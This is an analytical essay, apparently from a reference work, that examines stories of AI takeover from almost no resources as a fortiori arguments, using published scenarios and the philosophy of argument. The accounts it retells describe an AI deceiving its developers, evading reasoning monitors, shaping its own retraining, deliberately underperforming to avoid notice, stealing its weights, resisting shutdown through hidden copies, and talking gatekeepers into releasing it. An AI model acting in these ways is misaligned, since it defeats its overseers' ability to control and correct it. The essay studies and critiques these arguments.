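# Stories of an AI that takes over from nothing, as arguments for AI risk

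## Stories of an AI that starts with nothing, and the doubts they answered

In an AI takeover, one AI or a group of AIs permanently removes human control over the world. People who take this possibility seriously have often explained it with a story, and several of the best-known stories give the AI almost nothing at the start: no money, no body, no allies, and sometimes no internet connection. These are *minimal-asset stories*. Their tellers argue that if an AI could win from such a poor position, an AI that already had money, machines and human partners surely could too. This is an *a fortiori argument*, which reasons from a harder case to an easier one. How much it can prove depends first on what the AI in each story actually starts with, and in at least one famous story it starts with much more than nothing.

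The AI in these stories is *misaligned*, meaning that its aims conflict with what people want from it. Their authors usually argue that an AI indifferent to people, rather than hostile, would still have a reason to push them aside, because almost any large aim is easier to pursue with more matter, more energy and nobody able to interfere. In most versions the AI is, or becomes, a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including social skills. The idea that such machines might take control is about as old as computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage, according to a survey of AI safety research in the magazine Asterisk. The computer scientist I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Neither remark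 includes an account of how an intelligent machine would gain control, and the later stories are attempts to give one.

When reading these stories, it is useful to distinguish an AI's *capability* from its *starting resources*. Capability is how well it plans, invents, persuades and carries out tasks. Starting resources are the money, computing power, access to systems, allies and authority it has before it acts against people. A bank's payment software handles enormous sums with almost no capability in this sense, while a brilliant prisoner in an empty cell is very capable but has almost no resources.

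Some of the disagreement among safety researchers runs along this line. According to Asterisk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects the danger to come from an AI that crosses some threshold of intelligence and then improves itself very fast. Researchers around the funder Open Philanthropy worry more about the resources and information that AIs will have, and think AIs might seize power without ever being smarter than humans. Minimal-asset stories fit Yudkowsky's view, because the AI in them starts with almost no resources and its takeover depends almost entirely on its very high capability.

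### Four stories and their starting positions

An early and influential version appears in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume; the draft dates from August 2006. The AI in it thinks perhaps a million times faster than a person, so it can do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. But the hands, factories and couriers it relies on still move at human speed, so it needs what Yudkowsky calls "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. In the story it solves a hard problem in biology, orders laboratory work by email, gets a person to do the manual work, and about a week later controls self-replicating machines of molecular size. Yudkowsky writes that it then has no need of robot armies or blackmail.

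This AI begins with an internet connection and the computer it runs on. A computer that could run a mind at a million times human speed would be a considerable asset to anyone, though it is easy to overlook. So even in this very spare story, the AI starts with somewhat more than nothing.

Yudkowsky assumed so much ability partly because he was advising future designers of AI, and he called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption". If an AI would hurt people if given magic, its design is faulty, even if it never gets any magic. Overestimating an AI's ability is therefore a safe mistake for a designer, as overestimating the load on a bridge is for an engineer. But the overestimate doesn't help a reader judge how likely a takeover is. That reader needs separate grounds for believing that an AI would have the ability.

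The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general scenario in chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a guide written for an online reading group, divides it into four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful in improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and its intelligence grows explosively. Third, it prepares in secret by forming a long-term plan, pretending to be nice, and escaping human control if it has to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it. At the start, the seed AI's only evident asset is the team that builds it.

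Bostrom also lists six "superpowers" that would matter to such an AI: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Several of these could get the AI assets it lacks. It could steal money and hardware by hacking, gain supporters through social manipulation, develop weapons and surveillance through technology research, and earn income through productive work. An AI strong in only some of these skills might use them to develop the others.

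The conversion rests on a very strong assumption, however, because Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that can out-hack everyone else put together will soon have money, so most of the doubt is about whether an AI could become that capable. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose review the guide quotes, also doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points to the modest enlargement of the brain that gave humans their dominance, but Davis answers that the much larger enlargement before humans appeared had no such effect.

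In 2022 Yudkowsky retold his old story in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, hosted on MIRI's site. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work. The second item is a version of the story only a few lines long. The AI gets onto the internet, sends orders to laboratories, and bribes or persuades a human helper who doesn't know the request comes from an AI. Later, everyone on Earth dies in the same second. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone.

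Yudkowsky's general claim is stronger than the story. He holds that a sufficiently powerful mind could free itself from dependence on human infrastructure through any channel of influence with moderate bandwidth. Further down the list, he suggests that producing outputs humans look at would probably be enough. He also names several starting points for a fatal outcome. In one, the AI has explicit authorisation to build advanced molecular machinery. In another, it must break into the internet and pay somebody, and in a third, it builds a smarter successor on hacked computers. In the barest, it has only a two-way exchange with people, whom it is clever enough to treat as "manipulable machinery". The first of these AIs does not start with nothing, but Yudkowsky lists it alongside one that can only exchange messages, which suggests that he gives little weight to starting resources once capability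 is high enough.

The longest of the stories is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. A company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable and runs it overnight on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Sable runs for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for modern AI. It has long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons mostly in lists of numbers instead of English. It goes through more than a trillion such lists that night. If each were worth a single English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes on a video retelling that simplified several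 of these features, gives the page-by-page quotations.

Sable has no money, no helpers and no direct access to the internet. Galvanic has trained it not to escape and monitors its reasoning, but the monitoring fails once Sable's thinking drifts into forms the monitors can't recognise. Sable uses the training process to get out. It knows that Galvanic will adjust the model the next day based on its answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while it works on the mathematics, and the adjustment strengthens them in every later copy. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to, because a proof would attract attention.

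SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows the plot from there. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and copies on the customers' networks begin to coordinate. They steal the model's weights, the eight-terabyte file of numbers that makes up the AI, and obtain 2,000 GPUs through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted capacity. Sable then tampers with a smaller model that Galvanic offers to the public. Over the following months, its copies befriend lonely people, earn wages as remote freelancers, supply criminals with tools and sabotage rival AI projects. Sable creates a pandemic that leaves the world short of workers and dependent on AI labour. It does not understand its own workings well enough to make itself a superintelligence until three years after leaving the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustration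 and predict only the ending, in which humanity loses.

| Story | What the AI has at the start | What it must obtain | Ability the author assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, chapter of 2008 | Internet connection; a very fast computer | A human helper, laboratory work, a fast way to act physically | Thought a million times faster than a person's; solves open scientific problems alone |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | A team of researchers improving it | Money, hardware, supporters, weapons | Skills that exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined |
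| Yudkowsky, "AGI Ruin", 2022 | Some channel to the outside, usually the internet | A bribed or persuaded helper, laboratory work | Enough to overpower humanity from almost any channel |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable, 2025 | 200,000 GPUs for one night; long-term memory; soon afterwards, copies inside large companies | Its own weights, 2,000 GPUs, money, helpers, laboratories, robots | Strong enough to deceive its makers and hack companies, but not yet superintelligent |

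Sable only partly fits the pattern. It owns nothing, has authority over nobody, and lacks the internet connection that the AI of 2008 had. But computing power is a starting resource too, and for one night Sable has a hundred times as many chips as it later manages to steal. The chips belong to Galvanic and Sable loses them when the night ends, but by then it has the plan on which everything later depends. Galvanic then places copies of Sable on the networks of large corporations, which may be worth more to it than money. Sable does not have to break in, because the customers install it themselves. The book's story is therefore at least as much about a newly trained commercial product with a large company behind it as about an AI that starts from nothing. The story also assumes less capability than the other three do, since Sable spends most of the plot short of superintelligence.

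### A body, a network and a plug

People tell the story of an AI that starts with nothing largely because of what others used to say when they heard that AI might be dangerous. They said that a program has no hands, so the worst it can do seems to be displaying something unpleasant. *Resources for Chapter 6*, from the online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that the chapter addresses how an AI stuck inside a computer can threaten anyone.

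Yudkowsky and Soares reply first that an AI that can exchange messages can get people to act for it by paying, tricking, blackmailing or simply asking them, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* they add that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It might also take over robots, which they think are held back more by software than by hardware. They also give real cases of AI affecting people. Users protested in large numbers when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter them, and a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

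These cases show that text on a screen can affect the physical world. They are weaker support for the stories themselves, because a crowd that turns up by mistake and goes home again has done nothing as difficult as the stranger in the stories, who has to carry out delicate work correctly and without asking too many questions.

Other doubters granted that a connected AI might do harm but said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect it. They expected its makers to keep it in a "box", an isolated computer that could communicate only with trained and wary gatekeepers. Yudkowsky tested this idea in 2002 by playing the AI in an online chat and trying to talk a volunteer gatekeeper into letting him out. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, he had two hours and nothing of value to offer, and the gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous.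 At least two of them still let him out. The experiment is close to a minimal-asset story acted out by people. It refutes the claim that a forewarned gatekeeper would never yield. It shows little more than that, because only a handful of volunteers took part and, in the bet Yudkowsky describes, the gatekeeper stood to lose only twenty dollars.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Yudkowsky and Soares complain that readers often mistake persuasion for their whole argument. Their other argument, which does not rely on persuasion, is that any channel that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous. Burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete would make an AI harmless, but also useless. Suppose instead that it may talk to one person, Alice, and that its makers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. Alice will have to take many steps that she does not understand,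 since people who understood them could have done without the AI. By choosing those steps, the AI can in effect act in the world through her.

The argument is strongest when the AI is meant to supply inventions that nobody can check. It looks weaker for work that people can check line by line, such as a mathematical proof, where a narrow channel might be both useful and fairly safe. The Sable plot covers this case. Galvanic asks only for mathematics that night, and the harm gets out through the adjustments the company later makes to the model, not through the answers.

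The authors now find the idea of a box "rather quaint". Developers train AIs on computers connected to the internet, let them run code, and sell products that read customers' email and calendars. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* recalls old assurances that nobody would be dumb enough to connect a smart AI to the internet, and its authors expect real companies to blunder more than the fictional Galvanic does.

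Another doubt is whether someone could just turn off an AI that misbehaves. *Can we just pull the plug?* gives two replies. The first is that powerful AIs run in corporate datacentres, and companies are reluctant to switch off something that earns them money. The second is that a smart AI would hide its intentions until it had copies running elsewhere, perhaps on stolen computers or in the datacentre of a state willing to shelter it, and turning off the original would no longer stop it. The first reply works only for an AI that already has paying customers, which are a valuable starting resource. An AI with nothing has to rely on stealth or speed, so the AI in Bostrom's scenario feigns good behaviour, and the one in the 2008 chapter finishes within about a week. Sable benefits from both customers and concealment.

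Each of these doubts points to something the AI lacks. A story answers the doubt better if it concedes the lack and has the AI acquire the missing thing during the plot. A reader who thinks nobody would ever give an AI robots won't be persuaded by a story that gives it a fleet of them at the start. The 2008 story gives the AI a human helper in place of a body, and Sable, which cannot reach the network, gets its makers to carry it there.

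The authors say they wrote Sable's story with doubtful readers in mind. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* says they made Galvanic that way "to provide a challenge to Sable". Had the company taken no precautions, readers might have felt that the AI won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* gives a similar reason for the slow pace. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have gone straight to superintelligence. The authors consider this entirely plausible, but it would have felt less so to readers. The question page for Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also says they picked the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. The purpose of the 2008 and 2014 stories is more a matter of inference, based on how closely their plots match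 the objections of the time.

The fewer assets an author allows the AI at the start, the more ability it needs to reach the same ending. A reader who has stopped worrying about bodies and cables may well begin to doubt that ability instead.

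## The argument from few resources to many, premise by premise

An a fortiori argument carries a conclusion from one case to another by comparing their positions on a scale. *Generation of Explanations for Logic Reasoning* (2023) explains that such arguments can run in either direction. People argue from the greater to the lesser when they dismiss a strong case and conclude that a weaker one deserves even less belief. Tellers of minimal-asset stories argue from the lesser to the greater, reasoning that what holds in a minor case surely holds in a more extreme one.

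### Cider and whisky

In *Arguing a fortiori* (2017), the legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida explains the form with an everyday example: "He does not touch cider; he will certainly refuse whisky." The remark is persuasive, but nothing in it connects the two drinks. A man who refuses cider because it comes from fruit might still drink whisky, so the speaker must be assuming that this man refuses cider because it contains alcohol. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

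1. There is some level of alcohol at which the man refuses a drink, and he refuses anything stronger too.
2. Cider reaches that level.
3. Whisky contains more alcohol than cider.
4. So whisky reaches the level as well, and he will refuse it.

If the first three lines are true, the fourth must be true. *LFE #3*, a video on legal argument, denies that a fortiori arguments are logically valid, on the ground that true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. That objection is fair to the one-line remark, since the man may simply dislike fruit, but it fails against the four lines above, where one can dispute only whether the premises are true. In practice that can be hard to judge because, as d'Almeida observes, speakers usually leave out most of their premises and are sometimes unsure which scale they have in mind.

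Bringing in cider helps a speaker who doesn't know the man's limit, the strength of whisky, or both. Someone who knew both could just compare them. D'Almeida thinks that making up for such missing facts is the characteristic use of these arguments. Minimal-asset stories are attractive for the same reason. Nobody knows how much money, hardware and human help an AI would need for a takeover, or how much of each future AIs will have, but these facts aren't needed if an AI could win with almost none.

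In exchange, the speaker has to be sure about the cider. That is usually easy in the court cases d'Almeida collects, because an earlier court has already ruled on the comparison case, and in other disputes both sides may accept it. But nobody has seen an AI take over the world from nothing. Many people who worry about AI doubt that one could, and worry much more readily about an AI with money and datacentres. The argument therefore starts from the less certain of its two cases, which is unusual for an a fortiori argument, so its starting claim needs strong support.

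### The argument in symbols

Let W(c, r, e) be the chance that an AI with capability c and starting resources r achieves a takeover if it tries, in surroundings e. The surroundings include everything else that affects the outcome, such as how secure the world's computers are, how well prepared governments are, and whether other AIs would help to stop it. Let r₀ stand for almost no resources and r₁ for large ones. The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

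- **The win-from-nothing premise.** An AI of capability c would probably win from almost nothing. That is, W(c, r₀, e) is high.
- **The monotonicity premise.** All else equal, more starting resources never lower an AI's chance of winning. That is, W(c, r₁, e) ≥ W(c, r₀, e).
- **The conclusion.** An AI of the same capability, in the same surroundings, would probably win with large resources. That is, W(c, r₁, e) is at least as high as W(c, r₀, e).

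The amount of resources an AI needs to win corresponds to the man's limit for alcohol. The argument differs from the cider case mainly because its claims are about chances instead of a plain yes or no. The reasoning is still valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The stories are meant to support the win-from-nothing premise. The monotonicity premise looks almost trivial because an AI can usually leave an unwanted asset unused, though there may be exceptions, such as wealth that attracts attention.

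Starting resources are of different kinds, so one AI clearly has more than another only if it has everything the other has and something besides. Yudkowsky's AI of 2008 starts with an internet connection, and Sable starts with a large company behind it. Neither clearly has more than the other, so a reader convinced by one story can't use the monotonicity premise to conclude that the AI in the other story would also succeed. d'Almeida points out more generally that, of any two things, each is "more" than the other in some respect, and the person making the argument has to find the respect that matters.

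Readers can also easily overlook the words "if it tries". Lawfare's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares divides the case for doom into three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. W addresses only the second. Someone could be certain that a superintelligence would win if it tried and still consider the danger small, because they expect developers to give it decent aims.

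As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody builds a misaligned AI that tries to take over, and a 60% chance that such an AI would win. The overall chance of a takeover is then 6%. If a story persuades the reader to raise the 60% to 90%, the overall chance rises to 9%. That leaves a 91% chance of no takeover, and 90 of those 91 percentage points come from the reader's belief that no such attempt will take place.

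Whether an AI tries to take over may depend on its position. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an article on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a weak AI might just obey people, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals with them, and a sufficiently capable one might attempt a takeover. An AI that starts with nothing may therefore wait or never try, even if its chance of success would be fairly good, and W doesn't account for this.

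Yudkowsky's phrase "lower-bound model" can cause confusion here, because his lower bound is mainly about methods. In "AGI Ruin", on MIRI's site, he explains that he usually chooses molecular machinery as his example because people have analysed in some detail lower bounds on what it could achieve, and he considers those bounds "sufficient to carry the point". He thinks a superintelligence could do at least as well as the best plan a human author can describe, and might find a better one. This is also an a fortiori argument, but it goes from a worse plan to a better plan. If it succeeds, it supports the win-from-nothing premise, but it does not yet show anything about an AI with more resources. A reader can accept this argument and reject the one from few resources to many, or the reverse.

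### Same AI, same world

The inequality has the same c and e on both sides, so the argument fails if either changes along the way. Nintil's essay on AI risk, *Set Sail For Fail?*, illustrates how much the surroundings matter. A highly capable AI, in the form of a small datacentre, could do nothing of interest if it were sent back in time to the middle of the Amazon jungle. In seventeenth-century London it might be almost as helpless. It would have the same capability and the same datacentre as before, but its chance of taking over the world would fall to about zero.

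According to Nintil, the danger comes from combining such an AI with a connected society, where customers can rent computing power fairly anonymously and people often deal with each other through screens. In such a society, an AI can pass for a person by generating images, voice and video. The essay concludes that the odds in a contest between AI and humanity are not fixed, and that making society more resilient might be easier than making AI safe.

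Less fanciful changes in surroundings also matter. Most minimal-asset stories take place in a world that is not expecting a takeover. A real AI with large resources might appear years later, after companies have secured their networks and set other AIs to watch for trouble. It might also appear in a world that depends on AI for nearly everything, where a takeover would be easier. Before applying the story's figure to either case, a reader would need to work out how the different surroundings affect the AI's chances, separately from how much its own money and hardware would help.

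The AI's capability is even easier to change by accident. Suppose a reader grants that a superintelligence would have a 90% chance (an invented figure) of winning from almost nothing. The table lists everything this implies about AIs in the same surroundings.

| | Almost no starting resources | Large starting resources |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 90% (the reader's assumption) | At least 90% |
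| Human-level AI | No figure follows | No figure follows |

The reader could also assume that greater capability never lowers the chance of winning. A human-level AI with almost nothing would then have at most a 90% chance, which is hardly informative. With large resources, its chance could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

This matters because people who hear the stories often want to know about AI systems that companies run today or will run soon. The systems already connected to hospitals, banks and power companies have more resources than the AI in the story, which starts with only an internet connection, but they are much less capable. So even if a superintelligence could take over from nothing, that wouldn't show that these systems could, and the case for worrying about them has to rest on something else.

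### Two readers and some invented numbers

Two hypothetical readers, Nora and Daniel, both accept the monotonicity premise. Their figures are all invented and, unless stated otherwise, concern the same superintelligence in the same surroundings.

Nora gives the superintelligence a 5% chance of winning starting with almost nothing and a 60% chance starting with large resources. The a fortiori argument implies that the second figure should be at least 5%. It is already 60%, so the argument gives her no reason to change it.

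Now suppose that she reads an unusually good story and raises her figure for the penniless AI from 5% to 50%. The argument requires her figure for the AI with large resources to be at least as high, but that figure is already 60%, so the argument still gives her no reason to change it. The story might also have taught her how easily an AI could recruit helpers through text alone, so that she now thinks any AI would be better at this than she had assumed. That would be a reason to raise both figures, but it would apply directly to the AI with large resources, and she would not need the comparison between rich and poor AIs.

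Daniel gives an AI a 90% chance of taking over if it starts with almost nothing and a 60% chance if it starts with large resources. These figures are inconsistent with his belief that extra resources never hurt an AI's chances (the monotonicity premise). If he keeps that premise, he has to change at least one figure. He could raise the 60% to 90%, lower the 90% to 60%, or settle on 75% for both.

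Daniel can't tell from the inequality which figure is wrong. If he got the 90% from a gripping story last week and the 60% from years of thinking about how governments and companies respond to threats, he should probably lower the 90%. If instead the 90% comes from years of studying computer security and he made up the 60% on the spot, he should probably raise the 60%. An author who shows Daniel the inconsistency and expects him to become more worried is assuming that he trusts the story more than his other beliefs.

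Before changing either number, Daniel should check that he means the same AI both times. His 60% may have been for well-resourced AIs in general. If he thinks such an AI is equally likely to be superintelligent or merely human-level, and gives the superintelligence a 95% chance of taking over and the human-level AI 25%, the average is 60%. His 90% for an AI starting from almost nothing was only about a superintelligence, so he has not contradicted himself, because he gives a superintelligence with more resources a higher chance. I expect this happens in many real disagreements, since people often give one probability for "AI" without saying how capable an AI they have in mind.

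The argument therefore helps only some readers. It can change the mind of someone who thinks a penniless AI is more likely to take over than a well-resourced one. It can also help a newcomer who finds a story convincing but has never thought about an AI with money and datacentres. It doesn't help someone like Nora, who always thought resources would make the difference.

If Daniel's 90% is right for an AI with almost nothing, large resources can add at most ten percentage points to its chance of taking over. d'Almeida discusses a similar insurance case. A judge had heard evidence that drums of gasoline in the cargo, already a danger to an iron ship, would endanger a wooden one even more. Lord Justice Younger disagreed in the Court of Appeal. He reasoned that a fire large enough to reach the drums would already have doomed the wooden ship, so the gasoline added very little to the risk, even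 though wooden ships burn more easily. Resources likewise add least to the danger from an AI that would win without them, so a reader who fully believes a minimal-asset story has to conclude that taking resources away from such an AI would do little good.

### The same argument backwards

The monotonicity premise also supports an argument in the other direction, from many resources to few. If a superintelligence with large resources has a 10% chance of winning, an equally capable one with almost nothing has at most a 10% chance in the same surroundings.

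Courts also argue in this direction. In an Irish case that d'Almeida cites, an earlier decision had established that a criminal charge alone was not a good enough reason to revoke a prisoner's temporary release. The court concluded that an investigation without a charge could not be good enough either.

A sceptic can use the backward version to reject minimal-asset stories without examining their plots. Suppose she has concluded that governments, rival companies and other AIs would stop a superintelligence that controlled a large company's money, staff and datacentres. She doesn't need to ask whether a laboratory would fill an order that arrived by email, because an AI with fewer resources would do no better, however ingenious its plan.

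So believers and sceptics can accept the same inequality and draw opposite conclusions from it, because they differ over which side of it they think they know. Each has to start with the case that is hardest for their own view. The believer has to show that an AI would win with almost no resources, while the sceptic has to show that it would lose even if it had nearly all of them. It isn't enough for the sceptic to show that an AI with almost no resources would fail. Pointing out that today's AI systems have plenty of access and have not taken over the world isn't enough either, because those systems are less capable than the AI in the stories.

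### Mistaking the floor for the estimate

A floor is a lower limit on the true value, but people sometimes treat it as a measurement. The widow's lawyer in *In re Besterman*, an English case reported in 1983, made a version of this mistake. Her husband had left about £1.5 million. The lawyer argued that she would have been due £350,000 if the marriage had ended in divorce, and that "by a fortiori reasoning" she was due £450,000 because it had ended in death. Lord Justice Oliver did not accept that the comparison entitled her to more.

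d'Almeida thinks he was right. An a fortiori argument gives the new case the same conclusion as the old one, so the widow might have used it to claim what a divorced wife would get. She might even have deserved the extra £100,000, but she needed a separate argument for it.

If an AI has a 90% chance of winning from nothing, its chance with a fortune is at least 90%. Someone who believes a minimal-asset story may make the lawyer's mistake and conclude that the AI with a fortune is practically certain to win. A doubter can make the opposite mistake, which is probably more common. They decide that an AI has perhaps a 5% chance of winning from nothing, then conclude that the chance of any AI winning is about 5%. But Nora can consistently give the penniless AI 5% and the well-resourced one 60%. Similarly, a sceptic who gives an AI with large resources a 10% chance has only set an upper limit on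 its chance from nothing, which could be 9% or one in a million.

People who argue a fortiori often say that their conclusion holds "all the more", which suggests something stronger than a floor. d'Almeida finds a reasonable meaning for the phrase. If the man avoids alcohol because it gives him headaches, and stronger drinks give him worse ones, he might still make an exception for a wine his son had made. He would need a better reason to drink whisky, so the prediction that he will refuse it is harder to overturn. But this depends on the extra premise that the headaches get worse as the drinks get stronger.

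The corresponding premise about AI would be that resources let it survive more kinds of setback. An AI with copies in several datacentres can survive the loss of one, unlike an AI that runs on a single computer. This premise is plausible but stronger than the monotonicity premise, which requires only that the extra copies not make the AI worse off.

### When a story fails

A flaw in a takeover story doesn't rule out the risk, though some readers conclude that it does. In the cider example, if the man happily drinks cider, he may or may not drink whisky, since whisky is stronger and could still be over his limit. d'Almeida includes this among the patterns from which no conclusion follows. Similarly, an AI that would fail with almost nothing might or might not win with large resources.

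A flaw in the plot usually shows even less than that. If the laboratory would refuse the order, or the proteins would not assemble as the author imagines, then one plan fails, but W(c, r₀, e) is the chance of winning by any plan. *AI can win a conflict against us* claims that a superintelligence could win, while admitting that nobody knows exactly how. The failure of a particular plot would not refute that claim, but for the same reason the claim is hard to test.

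Nintil's author doubts the usual stories but still takes the risk seriously. The essay rules out overnight nanotechnology because the author finds scenarios that depend on it hard to reason about. It also assumes that the AI cannot keep improving itself and can manipulate people no better than the most skilled human con artist. That leaves an AI with fast reactions, perfect memory and superior planning, and the author concludes that there is still "plenty of risk". The essay assumes that the AI has a harmful goal and that safety research has failed, so its conclusion is about whether such an AI could win, not how likely anyone is to build one.

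When a story fails, anyone who relied on it should still change their mind. Suppose Daniel resolved his inconsistency by raising his figure for the well-resourced AI from 60% to 90%, only because he trusted the story. A biologist then convinces him that the plot could not work, and he lowers his figure for the penniless AI to 5%. He no longer has a reason for the increase, so his figure for the well-resourced AI should go back to 60%, where his other beliefs had put it. If he lowered it to 5% as well, he would be treating the floor as an estimate. A newcomer who had no opinion about well-resourced AIs before reading the story has no earlier figure to go back to, and still has to find out how dangerous such an AI would be.

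## Whether a human author's story can show that an AI would win from nothing

The a fortiori argument needs the premise that an AI would win from nothing, and the stories are the main support anyone offers for that premise. Nobody can run the experiment, so readers have to judge an imaginary plan that a human wrote for a mind much smarter than any human. Yudkowsky treats this mismatch as a strength, because a smarter mind should do at least as well as the author did. How much that helps depends on what "at least as well" refers to.

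### Three lower bounds

People use "lower bound" for three separate claims about these stories. An *asset floor* is the claim that an AI with more resources would have at least as good a chance of taking over, because the AI in the story starts with almost none. A *plan floor* is the claim that a smarter mind would find a plan at least as good, because a human thought of the one in the story. A *technology floor* is the claim that the best possible machines are at least as good as those that calculations from physics suggest could exist.

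A story can support one of these without the others. If its AI starts with a large fortune and follows a plan any novelist might think of, the story supports a plan floor but not an asset floor.

In "AGI Ruin", on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky asserts two kinds of lower bound. One is on technology, where he cites lower bounds for molecular machinery, or nanotechnology. The other is on the plan, where his "lower-bound model" has the AI email an order and use an unwitting helper. He does not call the AI's starting position a lower bound. José Luis Ricón, who writes Nintil, takes "lower bound" to mean the simplest threat model. That differs from both of Yudkowsky's uses, since a simple plan may be no more likely to work than a complicated one.

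In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treats the plan in his story as a minimum that an AI could improve on. He admits that it is only the plan he could come up with, and says he might find a better one if he had as much time to think as his AI does. A better plan might use a faster courier, or combine existing technologies in a way he hasn't noticed. He adds that an AI would switch to another path if it found one blocked.

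| Lower bound | The claim | What a high floor requires | Where Yudkowsky asserts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset floor | An AI with more resources would do at least as well | That the AI in the story would probably win | In neither text under that name |
| Plan floor | A smarter mind would find a plan at least as good | That the author's own plan would probably work | The 2008 chapter; "AGI Ruin" |
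| Technology floor | The best possible machines are at least this good | That the AI could build such machines from where it starts | "AGI Ruin" |

A smarter AI could use a human author's plan or a better one, so its chance of winning is at least the chance that the author's plan would work. Suppose the best plan anyone has written has a 3% chance of working (an invented figure). The AI's chance is then at least 3%, but we would need some other reason to think it would probably win.

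Yudkowsky (2006) described the difficulty himself in the draft of the 2008 chapter, though he was writing about engineering, not his story. He notes that an engineer may say a bridge will hold at least 30 tons without working out the exact limit, but may need much of the same theory to show this rigorously as to calculate an exact figure.

Even if a working molecular factory is physically possible, there might be no practical way to make the first one out of proteins in a beaker. Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so machinery of that general kind is certainly possible. But cells took a very long time to evolve, and they don't build whatever someone specifies.

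### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

When the science fiction author Vernor Vinge tried to write about a mind greater than human, the editor John Campbell sent the story back and told him that nobody could write it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with this anecdote, then argues that people can still know something useful about such a mind.

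Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* is this combination of less confidence about what a very capable agent will do and more confidence about the outcome.

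You can expect Deep Blue to beat you at chess without being able to predict its exact moves. This may seem paradoxical, since the moves alone determine the result. Arbital explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose you know nothing about chess and give each of Deep Blue's twenty legal opening moves a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your percentages, and does the same on every later turn. Your forecast for each move is the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue. But you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play very badly, because you know that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on the result.

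If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue does, you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed.

A defender of minimal-asset stories can give up every detail of the plot and still claim that the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares do this with their story about an AI called Sable. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of their book, they claim only that the smartest entity around would have many ways to do what no human had thought possible.

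The chess example supports this less well than it seems to, because Deep Blue and Kasparov started with the same pieces. The AI in a minimal-asset story is more like a player who starts with a king and a couple of pawns. A grandmaster can play without a queen and still beat a beginner, but would normally lose to another strong player that way. Chess players have played enough handicap games to know roughly how large a handicap a given advantage in skill can overcome, but there is no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

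The Argument's reviewer finds this part of the book convincing and offers an analogy from parenthood. A five-year-old may lie to one parent about what the other said, not realising that parents can text each other. Children can't tell which clues will give them away, and the reviewer thinks human plans to contain a superintelligence would be much like the child's lie. The analogy illustrates a gap in capability well, but parents also own the house, the phones and the money, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from thinking better. The book's own comparison of a modern military with an army of the 1800s has the same problem, because the modern soldiers bring modern weapons.

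A better precedent is the rise of the human species. Yudkowsky points out that humans began without impressive claws, teeth or armour and had to invent their weapons, which other animals could not foresee. The more intelligent side did start with few of the resources that counted at the time. But it also needed an enormous number of people and many thousands of years, and its rivals could not organise against it. The precedent shows that capability can turn into resources, but it provides little evidence about whether one AI could do this quickly, among people who might stop it.

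Arbital also acknowledges that Vingean uncertainty has a limit in very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play and extra intelligence gains nothing. A superintelligence can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. The world as a whole isn't simple or closed in this way, but some steps in a plan might be. If a laboratory made only the molecules on a fixed list, a cleverly worded order would not get it to make anything else.

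### How far known physics limits the surprises

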